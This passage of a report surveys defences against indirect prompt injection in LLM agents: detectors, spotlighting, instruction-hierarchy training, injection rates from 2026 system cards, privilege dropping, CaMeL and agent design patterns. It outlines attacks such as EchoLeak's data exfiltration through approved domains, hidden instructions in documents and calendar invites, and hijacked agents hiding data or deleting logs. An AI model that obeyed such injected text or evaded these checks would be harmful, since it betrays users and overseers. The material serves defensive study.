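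These results do not rule out filters that catch most attacks, or filters that use the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to those internals. But access does not guarantee safety, since Fomin's probes used the model's activations and still did worse on unfamiliar data.

### Why use an imperfect detector?

Published detectors have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them than against the fixed attacks in most tests. Liu therefore treats the measured detection rates as upper limits. Adaptation also lowers precision, because the detector catches fewer attacks while its false positive rate stays the same. If the detector in the earlier example caught only 20% of attacks, its precision would fall from 8.7% to 2%.

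Swanda and colleagues argue that a detector is useful even if attackers can get past it. They compare it with antivirus software, which can't guarantee protection either but reduces risk through monitoring, layered defences and quick updates. They work at Cisco, which sells this kind of protection, but their argument doesn't depend on the quality of its product. If a detector blocks 90% of attempts, an attacker needs ten on average to get one through. Attackers who have to keep finding new wording can't simply copy a published prompt.

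Failed attempts also leave records. If a detector has an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, the chance that an attacker makes ten attempts without an alarm is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The detector would not keep a persistent attacker out, but it would almost certainly record at least one attempt. This advantage disappears if attackers can download the same detector and practise on their own computers.

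Swanda and colleagues warn that a retrained detector may suddenly block messages that the old version accepted. Before letting a new version block anything, Cisco runs it alongside the old one, which also shows how many false alarms it would raise on real traffic.

The records are most useful when an investigator already has a reason to search them. If the detector checks all messages, only one alarm in twelve might be correct. But suppose a customer reports a strange payment, and the investigator checks only the documents the agent retrieved that day, of which perhaps one in ten is hostile. Then 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A biased recommendation may never prompt such a search, because the customer may not notice anything to report.

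## Limiting the damage when an attack is not detected

Every detector misses some attacks, so developers also need defences that work without recognising them. Some make a model less likely to follow instructions in untrusted text. Others restrict what the model can do if an attacker fools it.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting alters untrusted text so that a model can tell it apart from the instructions around it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a marker, so a furniture catalogue might begin "Our^new^desks^are^made^of^oak". Encoding converts the whole text into a format such as Base64, which capable models can read. In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells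 the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text.

Researchers generated 1,000 documents with simple injections that told the model to forget its task and reply with a keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised these documents without protection, 50% to 60% of the attacks worked. A warning in the system prompt hardly helped. Adding delimiters cut the success rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to 0%. Datamarking was less effective when models answered questions about the documents, leaving a success rate of 8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% for GPT-4.

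Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them a lot because the model made decoding errors. GPT-4 did well on most of the tests with encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. They advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the closing marker can add it to the document and write instructions after it.

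These results come from 2023 models and one simple kind of attack. Hines and colleagues thought the marks worked by showing the model where each word came from. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers instead concluded from their tests that spotlighting worked mainly because the marks broke up the tokens of typical injection phrases. If so, it may do little against an instruction without such a phrase, like the invisible sixth problem in the algebra quiz. The researchers also expected spotlighting to work poorly in some languages and estimated that it roughly doubles the number of tokens in the marked text.

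### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to give some sources priority over others. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) traces this idea, the instruction hierarchy, to a 2024 paper by Wallace and others. A typical order, given in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), is

system prompt ≻ user ≻ conversation history ≻ tool output

where "≻" means "takes priority over". Web pages and emails reach an agent as tool output, so they rank last.

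*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks, which form ten pairs that can conflict. The model first trains on examples of good answers, then on pairs of answers to the same prompt *x*. In each pair, answer *y*₊ follows the higher-ranked instruction and *y*₋ the lower-ranked one. In its standard form, direct preference optimization reduces

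loss = −log σ( β [ log (P(*y*₊ | *x*) / P₀(*y*₊ | *x*)) − log (P(*y*₋ | *x*) / P₀(*y*₋ | *x*)) ] )

P₀ is the model before this stage, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from P₀. The loss falls when *y*₊ becomes more likely, relative to P₀, than *y*₋.

This training makes a model less likely to follow a lower-ranked instruction over a higher-ranked one, but doesn't make it impossible. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models still often do this. The paper's method strengthens the influence of the higher-ranked text inside the model while it processes a prompt. On tests with conflicting instructions, this raised the share of answers that obeyed the higher-ranked one from under 18% to as much as 92%.

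Even a model that obeyed the five-rank rule perfectly would still be exposed, because the rule lets it follow both instructions when they are compatible. The sixth quiz problem did not conflict with the user's request, so the rule gives the model no reason to skip it. The same words can also be information in one context and a request in another. An email that mentions project details may be something to summarise, or it may imply that the recipient should send more details.

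### Injection rates in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what risks it found. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives injection rates for several kinds of work. The table shows the results when the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attempts per scenario | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
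|---|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmark | 1,130 attacks from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan | 1 or 15 | 0.2% after one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Not tested |
| Coding | Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer's screen | Shade | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
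| Web browsing | Professional testers | 10 | 3.7% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | No successes |

Anthropic ran these tests on its own model, partly using Gray Swan's attacks and tools. The safeguards are detectors that check incoming text and, for browsing, a classifier that can also block dangerous actions.

The number of attempts makes a large difference. In the coding test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, but they were spread over a third of the scenarios. If *p*ₛ is the chance of success per attempt in scenario *s*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

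average over all scenarios of 1 − (1 − *p*ₛ)^*k*

On the general benchmark, a single attack attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every scenario had this rate, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time, but Anthropic reports 20%. Some scenarios are therefore probably much easier to attack than others, and the average rate understates how vulnerable those are.

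Anthropic considers its tests generous to the attacker, who could practise on the test scenarios and try repeatedly without being noticed. But Shade had practised for the coding test on earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. In the browsing test, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, but an attacker could still succeed in as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that after a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent found no successful attacks, an outside researcher succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries.

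OpenAI's figures also come from its own tests. In August, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, and on an average of 3.77% of indirect ones (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 2026). In October, it reported that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection, a failure rate of 2.87% (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026). OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to make its models more robust (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026), and a model may well resist an attacker it has trained against better than an unfamiliar one.

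The two companies' tests rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI's indirect test found Sol the weakest of three GPT-5.6 models, at 3.77%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On the benchmark in Anthropic's card, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A buyer therefore can't treat rates from different system cards as measures of the same thing.

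Gray Swan has since published its own comparison. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it has also developed benchmarks with Nvidia and supplies tools that Anthropic uses.

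No model has resisted every attack. In Gray Swan's competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and broke every model (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). If a million agents loaded the same hostile page, an attack with a success rate of just 0.2% would hijack 2,000 of them. An organisation that can't accept even one such failure has to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

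### Dropping the model's privileges

David C recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If a context window contains text by several people, the rule implies that

the model's privileges = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

where *A*ᵢ is the set of actions that author *i* may take. The model may then do only what every author could have done without it.

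Nobody can tell which author's words in the context window led to a given output, so the rule treats every output as if the least trusted author had requested it. This would have stopped EchoLeak, in which a stranger's email made Copilot look up internal data. The stranger had no access to that data, so Copilot would have lost access too once the email was in the context window. The rule is a broader application of the usual remedy for a confused deputy.

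The drawback is that each new author can only shrink the set of permitted actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to answer an email with information from other recent emails. Under a strict version of the rule, the assistant would lose access to the other emails as soon as it loaded the one it had to answer.

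*APPA* (2026) addresses the problem of agents getting stuck after they take in restricted or untrusted data. Its software checks each tool call before the call runs and checks the returned data before adding it to the context window. When the software blocks an action, it offers ways to continue. For example, the user can authorise a single call, or the agent can process the untrusted text in isolation and return only a checked result.

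### An email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do, so that model can keep its privileges. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss at john.doe@company.com. One of today's calendar entries is an invitation from a stranger, which contains an instruction to send the schedule to the stranger's address instead. The task, adapted from an example by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, would run as follows:

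1. The planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program:

```
schedule = calendar.read(today)
message = LLM("Format this schedule", schedule)
email.write(message, "john.doe@company.com")
```

2. Ordinary software runs the first line and stores the calendar entries in the variable `schedule`. It also attaches labels that record where the data came from and who may read it. The planning model never receives the entries, so the stranger's instruction can't change the program.
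3. The second model formats the entries. The stranger's instruction may influence what it writes, but this model can't send anything. The software stores its output in `message` and carries the labels over.
4. Before sending the email, the software checks its rules.
5. If the call satisfies them, the software sends the email to the address in the program.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two rules that such systems can apply in the fourth step. One permits a call if the decision to make it came from a trusted context. Here it did, because the planning model had seen only the user's request. The other permits data to leave only if

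recipients ⊆ people allowed to read the data

so the boss must be among the people who may read the schedule. Neither rule depends on whether anyone recognised the stranger's sentence as an attack.

The stranger has failed to redirect the email but can still change its content. The second model might leave out a meeting or add a false one, and the boss would receive a schedule that looks normal. The protection also depends on the user's request, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy. If the user pastes hostile text into the request, or the planning model has a backdoor, the program may be wrong.

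Some legitimate tasks also break the rules. If the user had asked the assistant to send the schedule to the address in a supplier's latest email, the address would be untrusted data. A strict system would have to stop or ask the user to confirm the address.

Checking the flow of data can greatly reduce the number of tasks a system completes. *SPA* (2026) describes a different system that also plans first and tests it on AgentDojo, the simulated tasks that Liu used to test detectors. Without these checks, SPA completed 53% of the tasks in its better planning mode, and attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. All four successful attacks targeted the same banking task. With the checks on, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but SPA completed only 29% of the tasks. About 53% of runs stopped at a check, typically because the plan used untrusted output as an input to a more trusted tool.

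In this test, making the plan first had already prevented nearly all successful attacks. The flow checks stopped the last four, but they also reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The main reason to use the flow checks is to stop attacks that a fixed test doesn't contain, since their rules apply however an attacker words the instruction. A bank might accept fewer completed tasks to protect payments, but a company that only wants its assistant to sort newsletters probably wouldn't.

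### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models. They recommend narrower agents, designed so that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns for building such agents, including "code then execute", of which CaMeL is an example.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still change |
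|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Which listed action runs, if the attacker controls the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it receives untrusted data | The inputs to those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model processes each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | The value for the attacker's own document |
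| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only by a variable's name, and a model without tools processes the text | The content of the variable |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program for the task | The content that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes the final answer | The steps that run before the deletion |

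The recruiter's system could use map-reduce, in which a separate model scores each CV from 1 to 10 and ordinary code sorts the applicants. A hidden sentence in a CV could still raise that applicant's score, so the recruiter might interview the wrong person, but it couldn't lower anyone else's score or make the system forward private files.

A fixed plan can be too permissive if its tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only search and move commands. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Their stricter design gives each file to an isolated model that can return only a permitted category, and the main model moves the files without reading them.

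### What conventional tools still do well

When an attack is not detected, ordinary access control is more useful than signature matching. David C advises developers to assume that an injection could do as much damage as someone with direct access to the model's tools. If an assistant only needs to read a calendar, its account should have no permission to send email. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating the model as an untrusted planner and limiting each tool to the files and network addresses it needs. Passwords and access keys should stay out of the context window. Software can fetch a short-lived key when a tool runs, so the model has no key to reveal.

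Limiting outbound traffic can stop data theft even when a detector misses the attack, but attackers can still send data through an approved destination. EchoLeak got around Copilot's list of approved destinations by sending its request through Microsoft Teams and SharePoint addresses on the list. A list also fails if an attacker can collect the data from an approved destination, such as a shared document. The limit also has to apply where the request starts, which in the ShadowLeak attack was beyond the reach of a customer's firewall.

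Removing invisible characters is a narrower defense. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a hijacked assistant could use these characters to hide confidential data in an email, which even a careful user would miss when approving the message. Software can delete most of them from incoming and outgoing text without knowing what they encode, but it has to keep a few because some scripts and emoji need invisible joining characters. Deleting them doesn't remove white text in a PDF, which consists of ordinary letters.

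User approval works best when the user can see the important details of an action. A recipient is fairly easy to check on a computer screen but much harder to check through a voice assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions, so developers should probably request approval only for payments, deletions and messages to new recipients.

Logs help because attackers usually need several tries. David C suggests recording the model's input and output as well as its tool calls, and investigating calls that fail. An email assistant that suddenly tries to open payroll files is suspicious even if access control stops it. *SoK* recommends keeping the log on a separate system that the agent can't edit. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could delete the evidence.

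### When the harm is in the answer

All these restrictions apply to actions, so they do little against a biased summary or recommendation. Suppose a user asks a CaMeL-style assistant to compare office suppliers, and one of the web pages it retrieves is a slanted comparison. The program fetches the pages, the second model summarises them, and the software shows the summary to the user. Every step is permitted and follows the user's request, but the summary may still favour the attacker.

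The labels on the data could at least show which pages contributed to the summary. This record of sources, called provenance, lets a reader notice that a recommendation depends on a page by the recommended supplier, and it would help someone investigating a complaint. But provenance does not show whether a source is right, and a source's reputation is only a partial guide. In the SWARM study, the list of known propaganda sites missed most of the documents that supported a pro-Kremlin narrative.

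Comparing several sources is more promising when they are independent. For numerical questions, software can combine them in a way that limits the influence of any one page. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include this option in the map-reduce pattern. Suppose five independent reviews rate a desk 3.1, 3.2, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 out of 5. The average is 3.36 and the median, or middle value, is 3.4. If an attacker adds two ratings of 5, the average rises to 3.83 but the median only to 3.5. This protection ends when the attacker controls at least half of the reviews, which can easily happen on a topic that few others write about. Most recommendations also involve judgements that software can't reduce to a number.

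Zscaler's test of a fake cryptocurrency site gives some evidence that comparing sources helps, because no model accepted the fake when the material included the genuine site. Infosecurity Magazine concludes from the test that the amount of context matters a great deal. The evidence is limited, however, because only two of the 26 models accepted the fake without the genuine site. The researchers also supplied the genuine site themselves, whereas a real agent would have to find it among search results that the attacker has tried to manipulate. The test question also had a clear answer, unlike a question about which supplier is best.

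Publishing system prompts lets outsiders check them for bias introduced by the operator, such as instructions to favour a product or a political view. xAI promised to publish its prompts after the unauthorised change to Grok. But a reader can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use, and the method that Kuppa and colleagues tested biases a model without changing its prompt. Disclosure is probably a stronger deterrent to operators who fear embarrassment than to those willing to lie about the prompt.

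An auditor can test the answers by asking the same question many times with and without a suspicious document, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how often each supplier appears. This can show that the document changed the recommendations, so no one has to judge whether any single answer is manipulative. Detecting a small change can require thousands of answers.

The Global Disinformation Index used this kind of comparison to test its blocklist on Claude. The test required control over what the model retrieved. An outsider who can only ask an assistant questions may find that it favours one supplier, but can't establish why.
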